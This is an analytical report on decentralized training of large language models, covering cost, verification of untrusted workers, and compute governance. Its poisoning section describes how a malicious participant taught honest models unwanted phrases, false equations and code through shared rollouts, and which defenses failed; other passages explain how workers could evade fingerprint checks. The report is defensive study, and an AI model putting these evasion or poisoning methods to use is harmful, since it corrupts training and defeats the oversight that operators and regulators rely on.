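
These results show that Prime Intellect could keep a 32-billion-parameter model learning with rollouts from outsiders. Jaghouar and colleagues report no run of the same size in an ordinary cluster for comparison, so we can't tell from these results whether using outsiders' machines made the model better or worse.

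### What Prime Intellect kept under its own control

Prime Intellect controlled the trainer, the validators, the relay servers, the orchestrator and a discovery service. The orchestrator invites workers, gives them tasks and checks that they are still running. The discovery service lists the machines that have signed up.

Prime Intellect used relays because it decided that letting workers pass the weights to one another was not worth the extra complexity and risk. Each worker would have seen the others' internet addresses and could have attacked them.

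To join, a contributor installed a program that checked the machine's hardware and connection. The program sent the machine's internet address and specifications to the discovery service, registered the machine on the ledger, and waited for a signed invitation from the orchestrator. After that, it sent regular signals to show that the machine was still working. The relays' firewall accepted traffic only from active workers.

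Although the run was permissionless, the operator knew the address and hardware of every machine and could exclude any of them. Apart from the workers, only the ledger, which recorded who owned the pool and what each worker contributed, was decentralized. The run would have stopped if it had lost either the trainer or the orchestrator.

### How many people took part

Epoch AI says INTELLECT-2 combined the output of more than 800 nodes. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, mostly by account name, and two of those names closely resemble names in the report's author list. Both counts may be right, since one contributor can run many nodes, machines that dropped out and came back may have been counted more than once, and the acknowledgments may be incomplete. If 18 people owned 800 nodes, each had about 44 on average.

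For oversight, the number of owners matters more than the number of machines, because an authority can contact 18 owners much more easily than 800. The type of machine matters too. Jaghouar and colleagues mention that some workers were "full H100 nodes", which normally means servers with eight data-center chips each, much more powerful than idle gaming computers.

A later experiment suggests that the run did not need much hardware. In *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained QwQ-32B on the task from INTELLECT-2's short run, with the same number of rollouts per step. In one version, they used Prime Intellect's software in a single location, with eight H100 chips for the trainer and ten for the workers. The 100 steps cost $1,914. At $2.90 per chip-hour, that works out to about 37 hours, or 22 minutes per step, the same as in INTELLECT-2's short run.

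INTELLECT-2's trainer may therefore have been no bigger than one eight-chip server. The workers, with 4.5 times that capacity, would then have been equivalent to about 36 H100s. This estimate is rough because the two set-ups may have discarded different numbers of rollouts. But 800 machines that could each hold a 62-gigabyte model would have had far more capacity if they had all worked at once, so the count of 800 probably includes many that took part only briefly.

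### Whether pooled hardware saves money

The experiment was part of a test of Echo-2, a system by the company Gradient, which published an earlier version, Echo, in 2025. Echo-2 keeps the trainer in a data center and generates rollouts on cheaper machines elsewhere. In a press release, Gradient (2026) claims savings of up to 80% over conventional cloud-based reinforcement learning but gives no breakdown. The claim is unverified, and the savings in the company's own paper are much smaller.

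Song and colleagues report that Echo-2 cut the cost of training a model with 8 billion parameters by 33% to 36%. The conventional set-up used eight A100s, an older data-center chip, at Google Cloud's price of $3.06 an hour each. Echo-2 used four A100s for the trainer and a pool of RTX 5090 gaming cards for the workers, at $0.35 an hour each on vast.ai, a marketplace for renting other people's machines. In a separate test of breakdowns, eight gaming cards were just enough to keep the trainer busy. Cards costing $2.80 an hour in total could therefore replace four A100s costing $12.24, although each step took 8% to 9% longer.

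Part of this saving comes from comparing a large cloud company's price for A100s with a marketplace price for gaming cards. A developer who also rented the A100s on a marketplace would probably save less by switching to gaming cards.

At 32 billion parameters the saving shrank to 4.6%. Song and colleagues kept the trainer the same and compared the ten H100 workers with 76 RTX 5090s on a slow network, which lowered the total from $1,914 to $1,826. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model has to be spread over several cards. Song and colleagues point out that Prime Intellect's software ran on a fast local network in this test, which makes the comparison unfavorable to Echo-2. But a developer deciding where to train would face this same choice between ten chips in one place and 76 scattered cards at nearly the same price.

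The model learned equally well in both versions. This is some evidence that a slow network doesn't necessarily hurt a model of this size. However, the test ended after 100 steps, and the collapses in Prime Intellect's trial runs came after about 150.

Echo-2 also passes weights along chains of workers, a method that Prime Intellect rejected. The trainer sends the weights in pieces to the first worker in each chain, and each worker passes them on to the next. With an upload limit of 600 Mbps and a limit of 100 Mbps per worker, the trainer can supply six chains at full speed, however long they are. If it sent the weights directly to 60 workers, each would get only 10 Mbps. But a worker that fails holds up every worker behind it. When Song and colleagues switched off one machine mid-broadcast, output fell by up to 16% and took about five minutes to recover.

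Passing weights along like this is easier when the workers can trust one another. Echo-2 rejects rollouts in the wrong format but does not check whether a worker ran the right model, so it is closer to distributed training than to decentralized training with strangers. Song and colleagues describe INTELLECT-2 as fully decentralized, with contributors also doing the training, but Jaghouar and colleagues' own report places the training on a trusted cluster.

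*AuroraRL* (early 2026) describes another system for reinforcement learning over a decentralized network and also presents low cost as one of its advantages.

### Sharing rollouts instead of weights

In RL Swarm, a system from the start-up Gensyn, each participant trains a separate small model, and the machines exchange only text, not weights. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. In each round, a machine answers some questions and publishes its answers along with the questions and correct solutions. It then picks some of the other machines' answers, calculates how likely its own model would have been to write them, and trains on them as if it had written them.

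In a controlled test, Amico and colleagues trained eight copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and logic puzzles for 2,000 rounds. Each copy trained on answers to eight questions per round. Copies that used only their own answers collected a total reward of 562. When half the answers came from other copies, the total was 1,093, a gain of 94%. When answers to six of the eight questions came from other copies, the total fell to 946, and the models repeatedly learned and then forgot. The researchers suggest that good models were picking up mistakes from worse ones, and that the shared pool deteriorated because each model contributed too little to it.

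Sharing may not explain the whole gain. The machines discarded borrowed groups whose scores were all the same before choosing what to train on, while models without sharing trained on everything they generated, including groups that provided no training signal. The learning rate was also 0.001, more than 3,000 times INTELLECT-2's. Small models can often train at higher rates, but one this high may have held back the models that trained alone.

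Gensyn also ran an open demonstration on thousands of participants' machines, including ordinary laptops. A judge under the company's control sent each model random questions and scored the answers. Models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds. A newer model with 0.6 billion parameters did equally well either way. Amico and colleagues think better selection of rollouts might help such models, since participants picked rollouts at random without discarding the useless ones.

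RL Swarm comes closer than INTELLECT-2 to training without a central operator, because nobody runs a common trainer. The drawback is that every participant needs a machine that can train a whole model, which keeps the models small. INTELLECT-2 was 64 times the size of the smaller model in the demonstration. The participants' combined computing power also trains thousands of small models instead of one large one.

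### The runs compared

Some larger projects have used contributors' machines for pretraining. Epoch AI lists Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model by Nous Research, among the largest. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger project, which anyone could join.

| Run | Reported | Parameters | Whose hardware | What was central | Who evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | Contributors' workers, trusted cluster for the rest | Trainer, validators, relays, orchestrator | Prime Intellect |
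| RL Swarm demonstration | September 2025 | 0.5 and 0.6 billion in the reported results | Thousands of participants | Judge | Gensyn |
| INTELLECT-3 | December 2025 | 106 billion | One cluster | Everything | Prime Intellect |
| Echo-2 | February 2026, later revised | 4, 8 and 32 billion | Data-center trainer, remote gaming cards | Trainer and scheduling | Gradient and university co-authors |
| *Covenant-72B* (pretraining) | March 2026 | 72 billion | Open to untrusted contributors | No central trainer | Its developers |

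All the performance figures cited here for these runs come from the developers rather than independent evaluators. Of the reinforcement learning runs, only INTELLECT-2 used strangers' machines to train a single model with more than a billion parameters.

### Why INTELLECT-3 ran in one cluster

When Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, it said it would next work on models that use tools, on crowdsourced tasks, and on merging separately trained models to scale up distributed reinforcement learning. Seven months later it had a much larger model that could use tools, but it had trained that model in a conventional cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, built on GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Training took two months, including trial runs, on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. The model scored 90.8%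 on AIME 2024 and 88.0% on AIME 2025, well above INTELLECT-2, though the base model, the size and the training method had all changed.

The design of the run suggests several reasons for the change, including the time needed to send the weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a copy of INTELLECT-3 takes up 212 gigabytes, which would take 48 minutes to send at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved and about four seconds over one of the cluster's 400-gigabit links. Senghaas and colleagues used the faster links to switch the inference chips to new weights in the middle of an answer. They found this critical for training on long answers, but switching mid-answer would have achieved little if the weights had arrived 48 minutes late.

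Memory is another reason, because a worker would need at least three 80-gigabyte H100s or seven RTX 5090s just to hold the model, which rules out most home computers. The run also included supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. That stage needs a trainer throughout but no inference workers.

INTELLECT-3's training tasks also went beyond maths and short programs to searching the web and fixing faults in real software projects, with up to 200 turns per task. Prime Intellect built a central service to run the model's code in isolated environments, with more than 4,000 active at once for programming exercises alone. It also prepared over 20,000 software images for the repair tasks. Running these environments on strangers' computers would have meant sending them far more data and trusting them with far more of the training process.

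Senghaas and colleagues describe searching a single cluster for faulty network parts that slowed down the whole system. But Prime Intellect could inspect and replace those parts, and it did not have to guard against cheating.

Running 512 chips for 60 days takes about 737,000 chip-hours. At the $2.90 per hour that Song and colleagues assume for an H100, this would cost $2.1 million, though H200s are faster and probably cost more. Prime Intellect evidently found the price acceptable, since it chose the cluster for its larger model even though it already had working software for decentralized training and a commercial interest in showing it off. Together with Echo-2's saving of only 4.6% at 32 billion parameters, this suggests that pooled hardware is currently a poor bargain for a developer who can rent a cluster. The calculation would be different for someone who can't rent one, or who wants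 to avoid a cloud provider's questions.

INTELLECT-3's software did not require a single cluster. The trainer and inference chips were still separate, and Senghaas and colleagues say inference could run across several clusters. They also found that generation scaled best when each inference server worked independently of the others. Epoch AI thinks the run's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs.

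## Tests of whether untrusted contributors can be checked

Reinforcement learning on untrusted computers only works if the trainer can rely on the rollouts that contributors send. Some contributors may want payment for work they haven't done, and a few may want to change what the model learns. Others may carelessly run a damaged copy of the weights.

A worker could cheat by running a model that needs less compute, cutting answers short or picking easy questions. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a worker could also pass off old results as new. These tricks waste the budget and hurt training. An answer cut short gets no reward, even if the model was close to a solution, and easy questions mostly produce groups with uniform scores, which provide little training signal.

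False scores do more damage. If two of four answers are right and the worker swaps the right and wrong scores, every advantage changes sign, and the trainer makes the wrong answers more likely.

### Why validators can't just compare the text

Running the same model on the same question and comparing the answers is not a reliable check, because honest workers can get different answers. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which one calculation comes out as 0 on an Nvidia L40S and as 0.0020 on an A100. If a difference like that changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always output the token with the highest probability.

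A worker could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the worker did a calculation correctly, but these proofs are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, and that a validator would need another 18 days to check the proof.

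### How TOPLOC works

TOPLOC, the method Prime Intellect used in INTELLECT-2, tolerates small rounding differences. For each token, a model computes internal numbers called activations, including 4,096 in the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every 32 tokens, the worker selects the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values least. It encodes them as a polynomial, a formula that returns the right value for each of the 128 positions. This fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262,000 for all the final-layer activations for 32 tokens. A rollout of 10,000 tokens needs about 80 kilobytes of fingerprints, twice as much as the text itself.

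The validator runs its own copy of the model over the finished answer and finds the 128 largest activations at the same points in the text. It then evaluates the worker's polynomial at those positions. If the worker was honest, the results nearly match the validator's activations. If the worker ran another model, the largest activations are in different places and the polynomial returns meaningless numbers.

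Checking text is faster than generating it because the validator, like the trainer, already has the complete text and can process many tokens at once. Jaghouar and colleagues say that validation can be up to 100 times faster than generation, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1% as much compute. Karvonen and colleagues say that chips often process existing text only three to five times as fast as they generate it. This lower estimate is probably more realistic for workers that generate many answers at once, since they already use their chips efficiently.

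### TOPLOC's own tests

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed cases. They compared the 128 values' exponents, which give each number's order of magnitude, and rejected a fingerprint if more than 38 differed. They also applied two limits to the remaining digits.

| Test | Exponents that differed, out of 128 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, A100s and RTX 4090s in various combinations | At most 20 | Accepted |
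| Same model, different software for the attention calculation | At most 28 | Accepted |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 | Rejected |
| Different model | At least 125 | Rejected |

The gap between honest and dishonest work is wide, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors of honest runs, which guaranteed a perfect score on those runs.

The tests also used short texts. The hardware test used answers of 512 tokens, and a separate study of rounding errors went up to about 2,000. The errors grew moderately with length. A 10,000-token rollout has more than 300 fingerprints, so a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 per fingerprint would affect about one honest rollout in 320. In INTELLECT-2, a failed file could get a worker removed from the pool, so even rare false alarms could remove honest workers.

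Small changes to the model are harder to detect. In preliminary tests, Ong and colleagues could tell 8-bit from 16-bit calculation, but only by a small margin. They also expect models that differ by a slight training update to be hard to tell apart. This weakness matters in reinforcement learning because a worker that skips a download runs a model that differs from the current one by such an update.

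Miahi and Belilovsky tested their compression method on grail, a decentralized platform with its own fingerprint check. The check uses the 32 largest activations of every token and takes up 4 bytes per token, half as much as TOPLOC. They say it prevents workers from using outdated weights, which is a strong claim given how little the weights change between steps. Using slightly outdated weights is the least harmful kind of cheating, though, since asynchronous training tolerates a short delay.

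### Checks on the answers themselves

A fingerprint shows that the activations fit the text, but not that the full model wrote it. A worker could write an answer with a small model, then run the full model over it once to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that having to run the full model removes most of the incentive to cheat. But the worker could still save a lot of time because, like the validator, it would process the finished text in one pass, which is faster than generating it token by token.

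Prime Intellect therefore also checked how likely the full model was to choose each token. Most tokens have a probability close to 1 if the full model wrote the text. If a smaller model wrote it, there is also a cluster near 0 of tokens that the full model would hardly ever have chosen.

Another check requires each answer either to reach the maximum length or to finish with the model's end marker, which the model must have given a probability of more than 10%. This stops workers from ending answers wherever they like, but it can also reject answers from honest ones. If the model gives the end marker a 5% chance at some point, a worker that samples normally will stop there one time in twenty and fail the check.

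The remaining checks cover the assigned questions, the format of the file and the range of the reported numbers. The range check is the only check on rewards that Jaghouar and colleagues mention, and workers calculate rewards on their own machines. A worker could therefore report a reward of 1 for a wrong answer and still pass. For maths problems, a validator could easily catch this by comparing the answer with the known solution.

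### Why occasional checks can be enough

Validators don't have to inspect everything if workers can't predict what they will inspect and lose enough when they fail. Suppose an operator pays $1 per file of rollouts. Honest generation costs the worker 60 cents, and a fake made with a small model costs 10 cents. An honest worker earns 40 cents per file. If validators check one file in ten and merely refuse to pay for fakes, a cheat earns 80 cents on average:

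0.9 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.80

With a $5 penalty for each detected fake, the average falls to 30 cents, and honesty pays better. In general, cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the payment plus the penalty, exceeds the cost saved. Here the saving is 50 cents:

| Chance of catching a fake | Penalty at which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0 |
| 10% | $4 |
| 5% | $9 |
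| 1% | $49 |

The chance of catching a fake depends on how many files validators check and how well they check them. If they inspect one file in ten but recognize only half the fakes, the chance is 5% and the penalty has to rise to $9. Large penalties also cost honest workers more when validators wrongly flag their work.

A cheater who is removed from the pool also loses future income, but that threat is weak if they can return under a new name. In that case, the operator needs a deposit it can confiscate or another way to make new identities expensive.

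*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) tests a system for checking contributors, called Gauntlet, in a pretraining run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Gauntlet pays contributors by how much their updates reduce the model's prediction errors. It also gives each contributor its own portion of the data. An update should help more on that portion than on other text, so someone who copies another person's update is likely to stand out. Payments rise with the square of the score, which discourages people from splitting their hardware among several accounts. If scores rose in proportion to hardware, ten machines under one name would earn ten times as much as the same machines under ten names.

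This approach lets contributors improve on the prescribed method, since only the result counts. It would be harder to use for rollouts, because one worker's answers have a small and delayed effect on the model. Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behavior and that a single bad update can do harm before the system reacts.

Someone also has to check the validators. Most workers are honest, so a validator can save effort by approving everything without checking. Prime Intellect avoided this problem by running the validators itself. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Gradient, the company behind Echo-2, propose a system without trusted validators. The same machines generate and validate, and their operators can't tell which kind of job they have received. Validators must commit to their results before seeing anyone else's, and must reveal randomly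 chosen activations to show that they did the work. The system still depends on most validators across the network being honest, which is hard to guarantee if one person can register many machines.

### Poisoned answers

Penalties deter people who want money, but they matter less to someone willing to pay to make the model misbehave. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested such an attack on four small models that trained together with GRPO and shared their answers, as in RL Swarm. The attacker controlled one model, whose answers earned full reward but also contained something unwanted. Because GRPO reinforces a good answer as a whole, the honest models learned the unwanted part along with the solution.

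Blagoev and colleagues also tried two defenses. One checked whether the model could plausibly have chosen each token. The other used a separate language model as a judge to look for malicious content.

| What the attacker tried to teach | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meaningless phrase | Almost 100% success in about 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
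| A false equation | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Attack worked at first, then faded after 50 rounds |
| Unwanted code | More than 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

According to the abstract, the defenses prevented everything except the long answers, but the token check also failed against the false equation. In a separate test, the judge accepted only about 75% of good, honest solutions. A larger judge accepted 96% of these but let through 37% of the answers with the meaningless phrase. Blagoev and colleagues did not test the defenses against attackers who knew about them and tried to get around them.

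These success rates probably overstate the danger to a run like INTELLECT-2. The main experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters and a learning rate almost 70 times INTELLECT-2's, so the models could pick up bad habits quickly. The attacker supplied a quarter of the participants' answers, a large share for one person in an open pool. To insert the false equation, the attacker also had to choose its own questions, which INTELLECT-2's workers couldn't do.

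INTELLECT-2 was also more exposed because each worker wrote all 16 answers to a question, and attacks needed fewer malicious participants when one participant wrote all the answers. Splitting each question's answers among several workers would reduce this risk. INTELLECT-2's check on token probabilities resembles the defense that failed against two of the four attacks.

### Fixing the random choices in advance

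The long answers passed the token check because the model had written them. A plausibility check cannot show whether a worker submitted its first answers or selected them from a larger set. Blagoev and colleagues suggest making generation exactly repeatable and publishing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. If the operator also assigns the seed, the worker has almost no freedom to choose which answers to submit.

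Karvonen and colleagues developed a version of this idea that tolerates rounding. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the validator adds the same noise and should pick the same token. Rounding can change the result only when two tokens are nearly tied. The validator therefore measures how far the worker's token scored below its own choice, and averages this gap over many tokens.

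In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, which is still fewer than one long rollout contains. The method doesn't require workers to send anything extra.

The method was weaker on mixed hardware, which a pool of strangers' machines would have. With one of the three models, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the standard version couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers, though other ways of combining the scores restored good results. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test a slightly outdated copy of the weights, so it remains unclear whether the method would detect one.

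They also built an activation fingerprint to compare with TOPLOC. In the hardest test, with an A100 generating and an H200 checking, the fingerprint needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect subtle compression almost perfectly, while TOPLOC needed 32.

Disputes would be even easier to settle if computations could be repeated exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that controls every source of variation, so a validator only has to check whether two outputs are equal. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens at normal speed, then verifies them and rolls back if it finds a mismatch. Both would make checking easier for an operator that can standardize its machines. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where people use different chips and software.

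*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check the trainer instead of the workers. The trainer records a compact fingerprint of the model before and after every update, and a fingerprint of the data. A verifier then repeats randomly chosen updates and compares the results. For a 2-billion-parameter model, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

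Repeating a small sample of updates catches widespread cheating more reliably than a few false updates. A verifier that repeats 1% of updates would miss all of the false ones 37% of the time if there were 100, but less than 1% of the time if there were 500. Liu and Sharma designed the fingerprints to reveal small, isolated changes too. But the fast version of their system relies on a protected program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and they assume the trainer can't forge its behavior.

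### When the worker also runs the environment

An agent's rollout mixes text that the model wrote with text that came from tools, such as search results or error messages. The checks on workers described so far cover only the model's text. Suppose an agent is repairing a program and the worker inserts a false message saying that all tests have passed. The validator reads the same message, computes the same activations and accepts the rollout. A shared seed doesn't help, because the model really did generate the response that follows the message.

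*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a reward based on an inaccurate record credits actions that never happened. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends linking the task, the action log, the environment's identity and the source of each measurement before the agent starts, wherever possible. Test results and file changes are relatively easy to verify this way, but a document's accuracy is much harder to reduce to one check.

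INTELLECT-2 already had a mild form of this problem, because workers themselves tested the programs the model wrote. A validator could rerun those tests with little compute. It could also repeat an agent's work in a software environment if it had an identical copy of the environment and the tools behaved predictably, but it couldn't do this reliably with live websites, because their content changes.

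The safer option is to keep the environment on trusted machines and let contributors generate only the model's text. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a conventional set-up in which tools and reward calculations run across a cluster and the model's code runs in isolated virtual machines. With distant workers, every tool call would cross the internet, and the operator would need far more hardware of its own. There is little evidence on how well existing checks would work in this setting. Ong et al. and Karvonen et al. both drew their prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

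### Correct computation and permitted training

An operator can use a fingerprint to check whether a machine ran the right model. An authority also needs to know who owns the machine, who controls the run, how much computation the run has used and whether the law allows it. It can't learn any of this from a valid fingerprint, which depends on the model and the text. The fingerprint would be just as valid if the worker belonged to someone a cloud provider had turned away.

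Better checks reduce an operator's need to know who its contributors are. In grail, workers are anonymous and don't disclose their hardware. Gauntlet doesn't require approval or identification. INTELLECT-2 recorded each machine's internet address, but TOPLOC would have worked without it. Know-your-customer rules depend on someone identifying the people involved, and an operator that can rely on computational fingerprints and deposits has little reason of its own to identify them.

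*Training Witnesses* comes closer to what an inspector would need, for example to verify an international agreement, because its method can show whether particular data went into a run. But the trainer first has to declare the run and produce the certificate. A valid certificate shows that the trainer followed the stated procedure, but that procedure may have been illegal.

The validators' records could still help an operator that wants to comply. They link each accepted file to a model and an amount of text, so the operator could estimate the computation used for accepted rollouts. To get a total to compare with a compute threshold, it would have to add the computation used for discarded rollouts and by the trainer. An authority could use the result only if the operator kept the records and handed them over.

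## Projections of how large such runs can become

Decentralized runs would have to become much larger to cross the compute thresholds in current laws. How far they can grow depends on whether the methods still work at that scale, whether anyone can gather enough hardware, and whether anyone would choose decentralized training when a single cluster is cheaper. Epoch AI has extrapolated from the past growth of decentralized runs. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman simulates what larger runs on scattered hardware would cost. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Both studies focus on pretraining.

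### Catching up with the frontier

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized pretraining runs up to December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That was about 1,000 times less than Grok 4, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI presented in July 2025. But compute in decentralized runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and closing it would take

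log 1,000 ÷ log (20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI's own estimate is that decentralized training will take five and a half years to catch up, which is consistent with a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, it would catch up between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

The answer is sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI reports a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. Spread over five years, that is 14-fold a year, and catching up would then take 6.6 years. (A line fitted through many runs can be steeper than one drawn from the first to the last, so the two growth rates may both be right.)

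A newer run suggests slower growth. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman calls it the largest published run with a method from the DiLoCo family. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect reported 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, whereas 20-fold growth would have led to a run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2026. Compute at the frontier also grows about fivefold a year, so at this rate decentralized runs would never catch up. Two runs can't establish a trend, but Covenant-72B was still below the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025.

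### What Covenant-72B achieved

*Covenant-72B* is still the best evidence that pretraining works over ordinary internet connections at this size. Participants trained their own copies of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Downloads were limited to 500 Mbps and uploads to 110 Mbps. In INTELLECT-1, each exchange took more than eight minutes, even though the model was a seventh of the size.

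Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). Llama 2 70B took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens), and Covenant-72B took a little over half that. Its developers acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, and better training data could explain much of the result.

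Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-center chips more than twice as fast as an H100, could take part without approval. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed at some point in the run. The average round therefore used the equivalent of roughly 300 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centers have the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

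Epoch AI also thinks the methods can support much larger runs. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it estimates that sending fewer and shorter numbers would allow a model eight times as large, and that exchanging data while computation continues would double the size again. Developers normally increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so a model with 16 times the parameters would need 256 times the compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still about 40 times less than Grok 4 used. Reaching the frontier would require further efficiency gains, which Epoch AI considers likely but does not itemize.

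### How much hardware people might pool

Epoch AI expects hardware to be a tighter limit than bandwidth. It bases its estimate of how much hardware a decentralized project could gather on two existing networks built for other purposes.

Folding@home is a volunteer project in which people lend their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. A network that sustained this rate for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, comparable to the number used to train GPT-4. This is likely too high as a forecast for training, because the rate is a peak and a home computer can simulate a protein without holding a large language model in memory.

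The other network is Bitcoin, whose participants earn money for running specialized machines. Epoch AI values its hardware at about $30 billion, multiplying the network's speed by the cost per unit of speed. These machines can't train a model, so the relevant comparison is the money their independent owners have invested. Spent on AI chips, the same sum would buy a site drawing a gigawatt, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants in a currency they can sell, and a training project would need a comparable source of income.

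These figures rule out a simple continuation of the trends:

| Run or scenario | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Folding@home's peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, as implied by Epoch AI's ratio | 6 × 10^26 |
| AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10^27 |
| Size at which the two trends would meet | 2 × 10^30 |

Frontier training runs would keep growing during the five years that decentralized runs take to catch up, so the two trends would meet at a run more than 600 times larger than the Bitcoin comparison allows. Cheaper chips would close only a small part of that gap. Rahman cites a 1.37-fold yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, which compounds to less than fivefold over five years.

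Epoch AI concludes that pools could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer training, support runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than in 2025. It says the current growth could therefore continue for three to six more years. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, though, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Three to six years fits growth of fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap to the frontier would shrink.

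Some of its comparisons also overstate the performance of existing pools. It puts the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. The run's published settings, with about 200 million tokens processed every 21 minutes, imply 7 × 10^16 operations per second, about 4,000 times less than the data center. The higher figure is close to the combined maximum speed of the network's chips, so it may describe what they could do in theory.

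The world has enough hardware for large decentralized runs. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, of which the largest data center held less than 2%. It later estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of all AI compute. But most owners of the rest presumably bought it to use or rent out. Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to reach only a fraction of it, and does not expect them to catch up this decade.

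### What it would cost one determined developer

Rahman's simulation assumes a single developer with enough money to buy all the hardware, so the recruitment problem does not arise. This is distributed rather than decentralized training by the definitions of Kryś and colleagues. The developer wants to keep every site below the strictest limit in any published proposal, the equivalent of 16 H100s. The sites communicate at 100 Mbps, and the run can last about two years.

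The simulator calculates how much work the chips do, then reduces it by several factors to find how much compute a single cluster would need for the same result. Training separately between exchanges reduces the total by 2% to 10%. Compressing the changes that sites exchange reduces it by about 1%, an estimate Rahman took from Covenant-72B. The largest loss comes from averaging many copies of the model, which alone can waste up to 85% of the compute when there are many sites. Rahman compares training to descending through hilly terrain. If two copies go down parallel valleys, their average may end up on the hill between them.

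The cheapest simulated set-ups for passing three thresholds are:

| Compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Approximate cost in one cluster | Compute adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | $1 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | $10 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $100 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The thresholds come from a proposed international agreement, the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, in that order. The costs include chips, servers and networking but not electricity or staff.

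Rahman says that distributed training costs about three times as much as centralized training at 10^25 FLOP. The single-cluster costs in the table extend his comparison. They are based on an H100 running at 40% of its top 8-bit speed for two years, an assumption that matches the smaller results in his simulation. Each chip performs about 5 × 10^22 operations and costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network. At 10^26 FLOP, distributed training is about 38 times as expensive as centralized training.

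Rahman's results suggest that the sharp rise comes mainly from idle chips, though he attributes it to falling efficiency as the number of copies grows. The efficiency factor is 37% at 10^25 and 39% at 10^26, and the sites are equally fast, yet 138 times as many sites do only ten times as much useful work. The chips in the larger run must therefore be idle most of the time. At 10^26, each copy of the model is split between two sites, which presumably spend much of the run waiting for data from each other. A better way to split models over slow connections could make such a run far cheaper, so $3.8 billion is not a firm barrier.

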